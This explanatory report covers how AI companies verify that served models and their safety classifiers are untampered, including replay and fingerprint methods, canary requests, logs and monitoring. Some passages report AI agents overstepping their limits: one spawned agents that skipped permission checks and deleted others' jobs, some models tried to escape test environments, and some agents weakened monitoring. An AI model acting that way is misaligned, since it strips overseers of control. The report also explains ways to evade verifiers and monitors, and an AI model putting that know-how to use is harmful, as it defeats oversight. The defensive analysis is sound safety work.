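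The researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. The fix also made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. Even the improved version's slowdown of about 60% is too much for most large services, though the researchers had not tried hard to optimize the code.

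LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, widely used software for serving models, adopted the fix. *LLM-42* (2026) tries to avoid most of the fix's slowdown by generating text at full speed, checking it with a fixed order of addition, and redoing any part that doesn't match.

If a service can accept the overhead of making its outputs repeatable, the simplest check is to rerun a request and treat any differing token as evidence of a fault. But outputs repeat only on the same type of chip running the same software, so a company with several generations of GPU would have to keep a matching verifier for each or accept small differences.

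### TOPLOC: comparing the largest numbers

Before a model picks a token, its last layer produces a list of numbers (4,096 in the small open model Llama 3.1 8B). A different model, or the same model with a different prompt, produces a different list. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses only the largest numbers because rounding barely affects them.

Every 32 tokens, the server finds the 128 largest numbers in the list, ignoring signs, and notes their positions. It then computes a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, just as Shamir's secret sharing uses a parabola that passes through three. Storing the polynomial instead of the positions and values reduces each record to 258 bytes. A 500-token answer takes up about 2 kilobytes as text, and its records add about 4 kilobytes.

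The verifier replays the text, finds its own 128 largest numbers and compares them with the record. A computer stores each number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its exact digits. The record passes if it meets all three conditions:

- at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ
- where the exponents agree, the mantissas differ by at most 10 units on average
- the median difference between those mantissas is at most 8 units

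In tests by Ong and colleagues, at most 28 exponents differed when honest servers used different GPUs and software. At least 67 differed when the researchers added a short instruction to praise tacos, and at least 125 differed when they used another model. The method made no errors in these tests, and recording took about a quarter of a millisecond per token.

But the tests involved fairly large changes. Ong and colleagues expect slight fine-tuning and minor prompt edits to be much harder to detect, and an attacker is likely to make such changes. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that TOPLOC caught only 82.59% of tampering in tests that included changes designed to leave the last layer almost untouched.

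An intruder can also get around the method simply, by writing any text, running the approved model over it to obtain genuine numbers, and submitting those as the record. The replay will match because the approved model produces those numbers when it reads the text, whether or not it wrote it. This makes TOPLOC better at catching a company that secretly uses a cheaper model than at catching a saboteur, because running the expensive model too would wipe out the company's savings, while a saboteur isn't trying to save money.

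### DiFR: checking the choice of each word

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, close that gap by checking how the model chose each token. Many services pick tokens by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total:

total = score + T × random number

where T is the temperature. The seed determines the random numbers, so a verifier with the same seed can recreate them. Only the scores can then differ, and in an honest service they differ only by rounding.

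The verifier calculates the totals and measures how far the logged token falls short of the winner:

gap = highest total − total of the logged token

Suppose the model is about to name Feynman's birthplace at temperature 1. The numbers are invented.

| Next token | Score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queens | 4.00 | 0.30 | 4.30 |
| New | 2.10 | 2.15 | 4.25 |
| Boston | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.30 |

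If the log contains "Queens", the gap is 0. If it contains "New", the gap is 0.05, and rounding could easily have changed which token was chosen. If it contains "Boston", the gap is 4, which rounding is very unlikely to explain. The verifier caps very large gaps so that one outlier can't dominate, averages the gaps over many tokens, and raises an alarm if the average is higher than servers running the approved model normally produce.

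In the tests, honest servers chose the same token as the verifier more than 98% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues measured detection with a score called AUC, for which 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. They counted only alarm thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches. When they had quantized the weights to 4 bits, the method scored more than 0.999 within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's intermediate results in 8 bits, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The server doesn't compute or send anything extra, and the verifier needs one pass per answer.

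Mixed hardware made the method less sensitive. With one of the three models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, differences between two types of GPU hid a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The method detected that change when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the server. Karvonen and colleagues also found that some other ways of combining the gaps worked better on mixed hardware.

A second version, Activation-DiFR, needs far less text. The server multiplies the model's internal numbers, a, by a random matrix P that it shares with the verifier, which gives a short fingerprint. The verifier does the same with its own numbers, â, and measures the distance between the two:

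distance = ‖Pa − Pâ‖

This version of DiFR detected 4-bit weights from two tokens, with 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC. But as with TOPLOC, an intruder can compute a valid fingerprint for text that the model didn't write. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both versions of DiFR where the stakes are highest.

The tests altered the model's precision, the temperature, the seed and the sampling code. A model retrained to include a backdoor is harder to detect, because it would probably choose the same tokens as the approved model in almost every conversation, and long stretches of matching text would dilute any small differences. When the backdoor's trigger appeared, the model's answer might differ enough for a few dozen tokens to reveal the change, but only if the verifier happened to replay that answer.

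A single odd token is poor evidence that an output came from an unapproved model. When Rinberg and colleagues tested a related score on Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1% of honestly chosen tokens received the most suspicious score possible. If these tokens occurred independently, about 39% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one.

The company also has to stop an intruder from choosing the seed. Otherwise the intruder could try many seeds until the approved model gave the answer they wanted, and the replay would match. The seed should be picked by the server that receives the request, not the one that runs the model. *Sable* (2026) warns that an intruder could still make the model server refuse requests until it gets a seed that works for them, and suggests counting refusals.

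Many services speed up their models with *speculative decoding*, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Karvonen and colleagues propose a way to check outputs generated this way but did not test it, so a company that uses speculative decoding can't simply install their software.

### Later methods and exact proofs

TensorCommitments, the 2026 successor to TOPLOC, records the model's internal numbers after every layer instead of only the last. In its own tests, it caught 96.02% of the tampering. The server takes about 99 milliseconds after each answer to prepare the record, and the verifier takes 12 milliseconds to check it and needs no GPU. It does not prove that the whole calculation was correct.

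*IMMACULATE* (2026) handles rounding differently, by measuring how far the actual run differs from a hypothetical run of the model with no rounding. Honest runs should stay within a predictable distance of that ideal, and runs of a substituted or heavily quantized model should be noticeably further away.

Cryptographers can replace this statistical evidence with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. The verifier then needs no copy of the weights. These proofs are slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that takes 803 seconds to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion parameters, so an answer of 2,000 tokens would take over 18 days. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a random selection of the model's layers. Its method still took about 13.9 hours to process one request to Llama 2 70B,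 although checking the proof took 46 seconds. Some of these proofs also fail to keep the weights secret. Sable's proofs reveal parts of the calculation, so a company that used them for a closed model would end up publishing the model.

### What outsiders can test

People who use an open model through a hosting company can download the weights and regenerate some answers themselves to check them. At temperature zero, they don't need a seed to do this. The same model can give different results on different hosts. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation of companies hosting the Kimi K2 model, in which some hosts' tool use matched that of the developer's version only 61% to 72% of the time. A dishonest host could still pass a check done at temperature zero by running the genuine model only for those requests.

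Without a seed, outsiders can compare the general pattern of the answers. In *model equality testing*, they send the same prompts to two services and measure how similar the answers are:

difference = similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B

One test of whether two services run the same model adds the average similarity among answers from service A to the average among answers from service B, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two services' answers. If those averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.50, the result is 0.22. It would be close to zero if both services ran the same model. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, reports that this test used about ten answers per prompt and had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected a real difference about three times in four.

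Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model such as Claude or GPT, so they can only compare its current answers with ones they saved earlier. A difference could come from tampering, an ordinary update or a new system prompt, and the comparison doesn't show which. It would probably not detect a small change to a safeguard that is rarely triggered.

### The same name for many configurations

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a model's name doesn't identify a fixed system, even if it includes a date. A safety test applies to the weights, prompts, classifiers and software in use on the day, and the company may change any of them without changing the name outsiders see. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, then reversed it within four days, without changing the model's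 name either time.

Ristea and Mavroudis call a name i stable if the configuration it leads to, r(i; c), is the same in all circumstances c (such as the time, country and account) in which people want to rely on the test. Otherwise an auditor may have tested one system while the public uses another.

Researchers tested the most detailed identifier they could find, the system_fingerprint field that OpenAI returned with each answer to describe the system behind it. From March 11 to May 10, 2026, they collected 69,600 fingerprints from six model names, always using the same prompt, seed and account and a temperature of zero. The name gpt-4.1 returned 223 different fingerprints, and the most common one made up 7.2% of that model name's results. The dated version gpt-4o-2024-05-13 varied least, returning 37 different fingerprints, and its most common one made up 18.8%.

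The fingerprint may change with the hardware or serving software as well as the weights, so these results don't show that OpenAI changed the weights hundreds of times. OpenAI has not published exactly what the fingerprint covers. But a fingerprint that changes this often is useless for detecting tampering, because a malicious change would look like a routine one. Even a constant fingerprint would be weak evidence that the model was unchanged, since OpenAI's own servers supply it. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer interface.

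Ristea and Mavroudis propose attestation for cases where a regulator needs proof, and regular testing from outside for everything else. They suggest keeping a second set of test questions secret and replacing it from time to time, because a company could recognize the published questions and give them special treatment. If the answers to the published questions stay the same while the answers to the secret ones change, the company may have adapted its system to the test.

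### Anthropic's prototype

On April 2, 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building a prototype of "provable inference" by September 30. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes this as a way to sign a model's outputs so that others can trace them to a specific set of weights. Anthropic was concerned that very sophisticated attackers might one day get into its systems and modify its models after training, either to sabotage its work or to make the models serve the attackers. It expected reliable checks on where outputs came from to greatly reduce this threat.

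Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported on October 19 that the company had met the goal. The prototype runs on production inference systems, which answer real requests, and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, Anthropic also began signing all of its internal token traffic. The signatures had already revealed what Anthropic called "one extremely rare, benign integrity glitch".

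The company now calls the work "inference verification". It said the old name suggested too narrow an approach, since its aim was high assurance that nobody had altered its stream of tokens and there were several ways to achieve this. The change makes sense given how long exact proofs take. Statistical replay takes far less computation, but its results don't amount to proof.

In its update, Anthropic doesn't say which method the prototype uses, how much traffic it checks or how often it raises false alarms. Keri Warr, an Anthropic employee, co-wrote both DiFR and Rinberg and colleagues' paper, so the prototype may well use a method similar to theirs. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists a research post on the company's progress with provable inference.

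The one fault that Anthropic has reported came from the signatures, which serve a different purpose from the prototype. If a model server signs each token and the next machine checks the signature, the check will fail when a faulty or hostile program changes "do not mix" to "mix" on the way. But a server running a poisoned model would sign that model's tokens, and every signature would be valid. To detect the swapped model, someone has to compare the tokens with what the approved weights would have produced.

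The glitch is therefore good evidence that the signatures can detect a rare alteration in heavy traffic, but it provides little evidence of how well the prototype would detect a changed model. Anthropic has not published a test of this in which its staff secretly swapped the weights.

### When the model's answer is genuine

A classifier decides whether the user sees an answer but does not change what the model writes. If someone raises the blocking threshold from 2.5 to 5, the model writes the same dangerous answer as before, but the service now delivers it. A replay will not detect this change because the model's output still matches. The table compares what signatures and replays can detect.

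| Change | Signed tokens | Replayed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Someone rewrites an answer after the model has produced it | Yes, if the change comes after signing | Yes, if the log records what the user received |
| Someone swaps the weights | No | Yes, if enough affected answers are in the sample |
| Someone adds a line to the system prompt | No | Only if the verifier uses the approved prompt |
| Someone raises a threshold or exempts an account | No | No |
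| Some answers never reach the log | No | No |

A company can extend the replay to the classifiers. The verifier would run the approved classifier on each sampled exchange, apply the approved threshold and exemption list, and compare its decision with what the service did. For example, if the approved threshold is 2.5, an answer that scores 3.1 should not have reached an ordinary user. Classifiers are usually much smaller than the main model, so this would take little extra compute. Random samples will contain very few dangerous exchanges, so the company should add extra exchanges that score near or above the threshold.

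Missing records are harder to deal with. If an intruder can send answers to users without logging them, the verifier has nothing to replay. Rinberg and colleagues assume that an answer can leave the data centre only if the system can match it to a logged request. A company has to enforce this rule at the network's exit, on a machine that the model servers' administrators don't control.

Some records are missing at the customer's request. Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention", under which it doesn't keep their conversations. It could still replay a few of their answers immediately, before deleting the text, and keep only the scores. If it left those customers out, an attacker could swap the model serving them with no risk of a replay revealing it.

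## Testing that safeguards and monitoring are switched on

From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors used Anthropic's models without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. They had about 133 million exchanges on the company's human feedback platforms, where people converse with a model and rate its answers to help train it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed the gap that August.

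The classifiers were off because of an error, not sabotage. The company itself had authorized the setting that turned them off, so a signature on the configuration would have been valid. Attestation and replayed answers would not have revealed the gap either, since the servers were running the approved configuration and the answers were genuine. To find a gap like this, a company has to test whether each safeguard works on every route to the model.

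### How one flag hid eleven months of traffic

According to The Next Web, the contractors' traffic carried a flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use. The flag stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and switched off the logging of classifier hits, so reviewers received none. Anthropic still had the conversations, but someone had to think to search them.

Before Anthropic deliberately exempts users from its classifiers, it checks whether their organization is legitimate, whether it complies with company policies and how it protects its information. Only the vendors who supplied these 50,000 contractors had vetted them, and many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic plans for. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, for instance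 as a *red-teamer*, someone paid to try to make a model misbehave.

Published accounts of the gap do not explain how Anthropic found it. In April 2026 an outsider told the company about a stolen access key, a separate problem on the same platforms. Staff may have found the flag while investigating the key, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

Anthropic then used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search every message people sent during the affected period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

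That is reassuring, but the review was weakest where an attacker was most likely to be. Staff didn't read most of the red-teaming conversations, which would have included those of any attacker who had taken a red-teaming job. If 19 of the 378 (5%) had been real attempts to get help with a weapon, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in five. The review also depended on Sonnet 5 recognizing harmful requests, including any that an attacker had worded to look innocent.

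Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the risk of an attack, partly because most of the conversations were short. Its reasoning, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, is that serious help with a weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. But the contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, so they could have interacted repeatedly across many short conversations. Mowshowitz also doubts that repeated interaction is necessary. He argues that a single answer might be enough for someone stuck on one step of a project.

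The discovery also led Anthropic to revise a risk rating from February 2026, when the classifiers were still off. It had rated the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons as "very low", and its report had not treated the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic now says the rating should have been "low" and that other gaps of this kind are more likely than it had thought.

The August report describes two more failures that went unnoticed because there was no test to catch them. Filters that should have kept certain transcripts out of Anthropic's training data were misconfigured for several generations of models, and the company found out only while investigating odd behaviour in a recent model. In the other case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of some old instructions, the agent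 started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Staff found out when they noticed the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to check this against.

### Listing every route to the model

A company needs an inventory of every route by which a person or program can reach its models, because it can't test a route it has forgotten. The inventory should state which safeguards apply to each route. The entries below are invented.

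| Route | Users | Blocking | Hits logged | Exemption ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | The public | On | Yes | No exemption |
| Developer interface | Paying customers | On, except for listed accounts | Yes | Separate date for each account |
| Human feedback platform | Vendors' contractors | On | Yes | No exemption |
| Red-team exercise | 40 named testers | Off | Yes | 31 December |
| Outside safety evaluation | 12 named researchers | Off | Yes | Last day of the test |

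Staff who write such a list from memory will tend to leave out whatever they don't think of as a product, even if they know it exists, as Anthropic knew of its feedback platforms. It is safer to start at the model servers, which can count every exchange they process, and work outwards. Suppose the servers process 100 million exchanges in a day, and the routes on the list account for 99.6 million. The other 400,000 must have come through routes missing from the list. The feedback platforms averaged about that many a day, so even a gap of well under 1% is worth tracing.

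Counting would be less useful against the stolen key, which contractors at data-labelling vendors obtained by exploiting a flaw in a data collection platform and used to reach models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models at the time, which they could use without biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic closed off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The traffic came through a vendor environment that the company already knew about, so the totals might well have matched. The inventory therefore also has to record which models each key can reach, and the servers have to enforce that limit.

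### Safeguards on by default

If each route's own software has to call the classifier, a new route has no protection until an engineer remembers to add the call. It is safer for the model servers to send every answer to the classifier and withhold any answer it would block unless the user has a valid exemption. A route that engineers forget to configure then gets the full safeguards, and its users will complain if they need looser ones.

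An exemption should state exactly which safeguards it disables. A label such as "internal use" describes where traffic comes from, so an engineer might reasonably apply it to a contractor platform without knowing that it disables a weapons filter. An exemption called "no biological blocking", with a list of named users, a reason and two approvers, is much harder to apply by accident.

The exemption flag should also expire. If it had lapsed every 90 days, someone would have had to renew it three times during the eleven months. Busy people renew things out of habit, so the renewal form should show how many people the exemption covers and how much they use the model. An approver who expected a few hundred employees would then have seen 50,000 contractors. The service should warn users a couple of weeks before an exemption lapses, then switch the blocking back on rather than cut off their access.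 Otherwise, researchers will ask for permanent exemptions.

Blocking and logging need separate switches. A red-teamer may need to see answers that the classifier would normally block, but rarely needs the company to stop logging classifier hits. If logging had stayed on, Anthropic's reviewers would have received a stream of hits from the feedback platforms from the first day, and would presumably have asked why users were still getting the answers.

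The raw conversations made the later search possible, and a company may not have those either. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, including for customers whose data it has not kept until now. That helps with attacks that unfold over several weeks, but 30 days of data would cover only about 9% of an eleven-month gap. A log of classifier hits takes up far less space and reveals less about users than whole conversations, so the company could keep it for longer.

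### When a classifier does not answer

A classifier can also stop working without anyone changing a setting, because it crashes, runs out of memory or responds too slowly. Engineers have to decide whether the service then *fails open*, delivering the answer unchecked, or *fails closed*, withholding it. Failing open is tempting because users notice an outage but not a missing check.

The last machine before the user, often called a *gateway*, can fail closed by blocking any answer that arrives without a receipt. The receipt is a short record, signed by the classifier, that contains the answer's digest, the answer's score and the release the classifier is running. The gateway delivers the answer only if the receipt is valid and the score is below the approved threshold. If the user has an exemption, the receipt must also include the exemption's number, and the gateway checks that the exemption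 is still in force.

Receipts for exempt traffic would have been essential in Anthropic's case. A rule that withheld answers when a classifier failed to respond would have made no difference, because the flag meant the service was not waiting for the classifier.

Failing closed makes the service somewhat less available. If the classifier is down 0.1% of the time, the service is down for about nine hours a year. With two copies that fail independently, downtime falls to about half a minute a year, though copies that run the same software will sometimes crash for the same reason. While the classifier is down, a company could also switch to a less capable model that it considers safe without the classifier, so that most users still get an answer.

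### What Anthropic changed in August 2026

On August 31, Anthropic announced that it had extended its offline monitoring, which reviews conversations after the fact, to most of the remaining ways its staff use its most advanced models as agents. It said it was also building the controls mentioned earlier, which should stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. It also announced a new classifier for its evaluations, which checks whether a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. If the classifier detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

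Anthropic presented these measures as a response to incidents during cybersecurity tests that summer. It did not mention the gap on the feedback platforms, but some of the measures are also relevant to that gap. The company said it had learned from the incidents that it was relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside evaluators who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify that configuration before every evaluation, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. A company could routinely test a classifier in a similar way, by sending it something it should block.

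The wider monitoring would probably have recorded the agent that deleted other people's jobs, since that was internal agent use. The contractors were not employees running agents, so it is not clear that either the monitoring or the planned controls would have covered them. The company needs the inventory and the defaults for the contractors.

### Canary requests

A *canary request* is a test input that the company sends to the live service, knowing what the correct response is. If the service answers a canary request that the classifier should block, something is wrong. Because the request passes through the whole system, it can reveal a crashed classifier, a forgotten route or a misused flag, even if the tester doesn't know which to look for.

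Testing that a classifier is switched on differs from testing the classifier itself. When Anthropic loosened its biology classifier to allow more harmless research questions, it retrained the model and verified that it would still generally trigger on harmful content, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Such a check shows that the classifier works when it runs. The classifiers weren't running on the feedback platforms, so even a perfect score would not have shown that those platforms were protected.

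Test requests should not ask for anything dangerous, because the model may write a real answer if the safeguard is off. Antivirus companies solve this problem with the EICAR test file, a harmless 68-character text that, by agreement, their products report as if it were a virus. An AI company could likewise train its classifier to block a meaningless secret phrase.

The phrase would show that the classifier is connected, but little about the threshold. If it scores 10, the service will block it whether the threshold is 2.5 or 5. To detect an edit like the one in the earlier threshold example, the company also needs harmless requests that score close to the approved value. With a threshold of 2.5, the service should block a request that scores 2.7 and answer one that scores 2.3. Testing both would reveal any shift of more than 0.2 in either direction. The company has to measure the requests'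 scores again whenever it retrains the classifier.

The smaller the share of traffic that has lost its protection, the more test requests it takes to find the fault. If 1% of traffic is affected and each request takes a random path through the service, the chance that at least one of 300 requests reaches an unprotected part is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A company that sends one request a minute would therefore probably find the fault within five hours. If only 0.1% of traffic is affected, the same chance of finding it requires about 3,000 requests, or about two days at that rate.

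This assumes that the test requests can reach the affected part. They can when one server in a hundred has a broken classifier, because the service spreads requests across its servers. But if someone has exempted one customer's account, the company won't find the exemption by sending requests from its test accounts, however many it sends, because those requests never pass through it. In Anthropic's case, all the traffic on the feedback platforms was unprotected, so a single request through one of those platforms would have exposed the problem in May 2025, while no number of requests through the public app would have.

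A company should therefore divide its canary requests among its routes instead of sending them all through the most convenient one. Sending one request per hour through each of twenty routes adds up to 480 requests a day, a trivial load for a large service. Testing every customer's account this way is less practical. The requests would appear in customers' records and bills unless the company built a tool for acting as any customer, and that tool would be valuable to an intruder.

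An insider who knows which accounts send the tests can leave the classifier on for those accounts and switch it off for everyone else. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions when it detected a laboratory test. A team that doesn't run the classifiers could make the tests harder to recognize by sending them from new accounts, in varied wording and from outside the company's network.

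A healthy service will occasionally fail a test. If a request near the threshold gets through 1% of the time because of rounding or an unusual batch, 300 such requests will produce about three failures. The testing program can repeat each failed request several times on the same server and alert staff only if the request keeps failing.

### Block rates and running settings

A company can also watch how often its classifiers block something. This needs no test requests and covers every real user, but the company has to count each route separately. The feedback platforms handled roughly 400,000 exchanges a day. At the refusal rates Cunningham and colleagues reported, they would have produced about 200 refusals a day with Anthropic's 2026 classifiers and about 1,500 with the older ones. The contractors' conversations may have differed a lot from public traffic, but with so many red-teamers among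 the contractors, there would almost certainly have been some refusals.

With 200 refusals expected a day, the chance of a given hour passing without any is about one in 4,000, so an alert on that route could have gone off on the first morning. In company-wide figures, the missing refusals could easily have been lost in the daily variation. The alert also has to go off when data are missing, because many monitoring tools treat missing data as nothing to report. The flag had also switched off logging, so a chart of hits for the feedback platforms would have been blank.

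A more direct check compares the settings in use with the approved ones. Each server reports the threshold, prompt and exemptions it currently holds in memory, and a separate program compares them with the signed release every few minutes. Google runs a similar check on its own software at least once a day. The next comparison will find even a single unauthorized exemption, because it covers whole lists rather than samples. An intruder with full control of a server could make it report false settings, so a company still needs attestation or canary requests as a cross-check.

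| Problem | Canary requests | Block rate for each route | Comparison with approved settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approved flag disables the classifier on a whole route | Found, if a request uses that route | Found, if a blank also raises an alert | Missed |
| A classifier crashes and the service fails open | Found | Found on a busy route | Missed: no setting has changed |
| Someone raises the threshold slightly without approval | Found, with requests that score near the threshold | Possibly missed | Found |
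| Someone exempts one account without approval | Missed | Missed | Found |
| The classifier is off on a route missing from the inventory | Missed | Missed | Missed, unless the servers report every route |

The comparison fails in the first row because it treats whatever the company approved as correct. An easy partial fix is for the checking program to also apply a few fixed rules to the approved settings. For example, no exemption may cover more than 1,000 people, and no route may have both blocking and logging switched off. Either rule would have rejected the flag on the feedback platforms. But someone has to think of the rules beforehand, and the company will learn many of them from its own accidents.

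### Keeping the monitoring on

Someone who tampers with a safeguard will want to remove the records and alerts that all these checks produce. One precaution is a *hash-chained log*, in which each entry's digest is computed from both the entry and the previous digest, as in the hardware register of a measured start-up. The entries and digests here are invented.

| Time | Entry | Digest |
|---|---|---|
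| 09:00 | Exemption added for account 71 | 6d02f1c8 |
| 09:04 | Account 71: score 4.1, answer delivered | b95a3e70 |
| 09:05 | Account 18: score 0.2, answer delivered | 20c7d94b |

If someone deletes the 09:04 entry, the last digest no longer matches the entries before it. But the log's administrator could hide the deletion by recalculating every later digest. So a separate team has to keep the log, or at least receive the newest digest every minute and store it where the administrator can't reach it. Rewriting an older entry then produces a digest that differs from the stored copy. A Merkle tree would make it faster to check one entry in a very long log, but a plain chain protects the order and content just as well.

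A chain protects only what the service has written to the log. In Anthropic's case, the hits had never entered the log, so there was nothing to alter. The gateway can make missing entries detectable by numbering every exchange consecutively. If the log goes from 5,017 to 5,019, an entry is missing, whether because of tampering or a fault.

A monitoring program can also stop running, and a stopped program raises no alerts. To guard against this, the program can send a *heartbeat*, a short signal at regular intervals, to a separate system that raises the alarm when the signal doesn't arrive. If the program sends one signal a minute and the network loses 1% of them at random, an alarm triggered by a single missed signal would go off about 14 times a day, and staff would soon mute it. Requiring three missed signals in a row reduces this to about one false alarm every two years, with a delay of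 only a few minutes.

The monitoring program may keep sending heartbeats while it reads nothing, for instance after someone has set its sampling rate to zero. Each heartbeat should therefore include the number of exchanges the program has read since the previous heartbeat, so that the receiving system can compare that number with the gateway's count.

A monitor that works as intended can still miss problems if it samples little of the traffic. Anthropic runs two monitors on its staff's use of its models. One reads 25% of the traffic in which common coding agents might take an action with real consequences, 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and, inconsistently, 0.02% of all traffic. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led the company to raise its risk rating for misaligned models all occurred in traffic sampled at the 0.2% rate. At that rate,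 a monitor has a 0.6% chance of reading at least one of three given conversations. The other monitor adds some coverage, and the company reads in full anything it flags.

After sampling, a second stage discards likely false alarms before staff see them. Mowshowitz points out that this stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the company's tests it also discarded most of the real problems. He would worry less if those losses were random, since a model that keeps misbehaving would eventually get caught. If the filter always drops the same kind of case, more sampling won't help. He also objects to leaving any category of traffic unread, however harmless it looks, and suggests giving every output a small chance of review.

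People who are subject to monitoring shouldn't be able to change it. A company can let their accounts add log entries but not edit or delete them, and can keep the monitoring settings in a repository that only another team controls. This applies to software agents as well as employees. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its monitoring, ABC News reported. An agent normally has the permissions of whoever started it, so the company has to remove the agent's access to monitoring even when the employee has that access.

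Anthropic acknowledges that there are still some simple ways to disable its internal monitoring, and has withheld the details from the public version of its report. An employee of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as the ones Anthropic already knew about. This suggests that Anthropic knows its system well, but it also means that the worst known weaknesses were still there.

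An alert is useful only if the person reviewing it takes it seriously. Reviewers at Anthropic read about 50 of the most concerning records of agents' work each week. In a separate process for checking the tasks it uses to train models, Anthropic found that people had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which kept flawed tasks in use too long. A company can test its reviewers by planting a few known problems among the real alerts and counting how many they catch. It can also hold an unannounced drill, in which a small team switches off the classifier on a route that only the team uses and times how long the rest of the company takes to notice.

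## What developers promise and what outsiders can check

So far, developers run nearly all the checks on their own systems, and users, regulators and government customers depend mostly on what they choose to publish. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all say more about stopping thieves from copying model weights than about stopping anyone from changing them. They say very little about who may change a classifier's threshold or an exemption list. Government rules have much the same gap. No outside reviewer seems to have published a check of whether a company's live settings match the approved ones.

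The documents also differ in force. Some make commitments, some set goals that the company may revise, and some report what it already does.

### Anthropic's 2024 plan

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety policy. An October 2024 entry lists the security controls Anthropic planned for more dangerous models. The company would use frameworks such as SLSA to protect software builds and deployment, and would require provenance for software packages. It would also require review of production code and multi-party authorization for access to weights. New production infrastructure would have to be defined in files, with the security team reviewing changes. Anthropic would also plant fake model weights to catch intruders.

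Doing all this would make a company's systems hard to tamper with, but Anthropic called the descriptions non-binding. It said many of the measures were already in place, without saying which. The plan doesn't specify an SLSA level, so unsigned provenance, which is enough for Build Level 1, might satisfy it. The plan would allow only approved software on "every endpoint," which seems to mean mainly employees' computers, whereas Google's check on Borg stops unapproved programs from running on servers.

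Anthropic has since introduced two-person access to weights, but it doesn't seem to have said what SLSA level its builds reach or whether the infrastructure rule covers thresholds and prompts.

### The insiders left out of the promise

The *ASL-3 Security Standard* is the level of protection Anthropic promised for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It aims to protect the models' weights against theft by most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing the first model under the standard, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude more insiders from the attackers the standard covers. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

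Under the policy, an insider counted as "sophisticated" if they had standing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. Anyone else was a "basic" insider, however skilled. Sophisticated insiders include the people best placed to swap a weights file or change a setting in memory. They still face controls such as two-person access, but Anthropic did not promise that those controls would stop them.

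Critics objected that outsiders often get in by taking over an employee's account. If the exclusion covers many technical staff, a criminal group that hacks one of them gets the same access as the insiders Anthropic doesn't promise to protect against, even though the policy still promised protection against criminal groups. This seems the best of the objections, because a standard for stopping criminal groups must also cover hacked employee accounts.

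A second dispute, in November 2025, concerned the cloud companies that run Claude. A critic argued that executives at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could order staff to open the servers and extract the weights, and that Anthropic was therefore breaking its promise to resist corporate spies. Anthropic's deputy security chief replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. Another employee said the May amendment put this threat out of scope because "insider" meant anyone with authorized access, including a partner's staff. The critic answered that almost nobody reads "insider" that way, and that many people at a cloud company can reach the machines without being authorized to see the weights.

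The Anthropic employee held to that reading but offered to push for clearer wording. The employee said the main worry for models at this level was individual terrorists and small groups, who are unlikely to command a cloud company's staff. That is a fair reason to accept some risk of theft by a large American company. It applies less well to tampering, because a cloud employee who altered a server could weaken the safeguards for everyone it serves, including terrorists.

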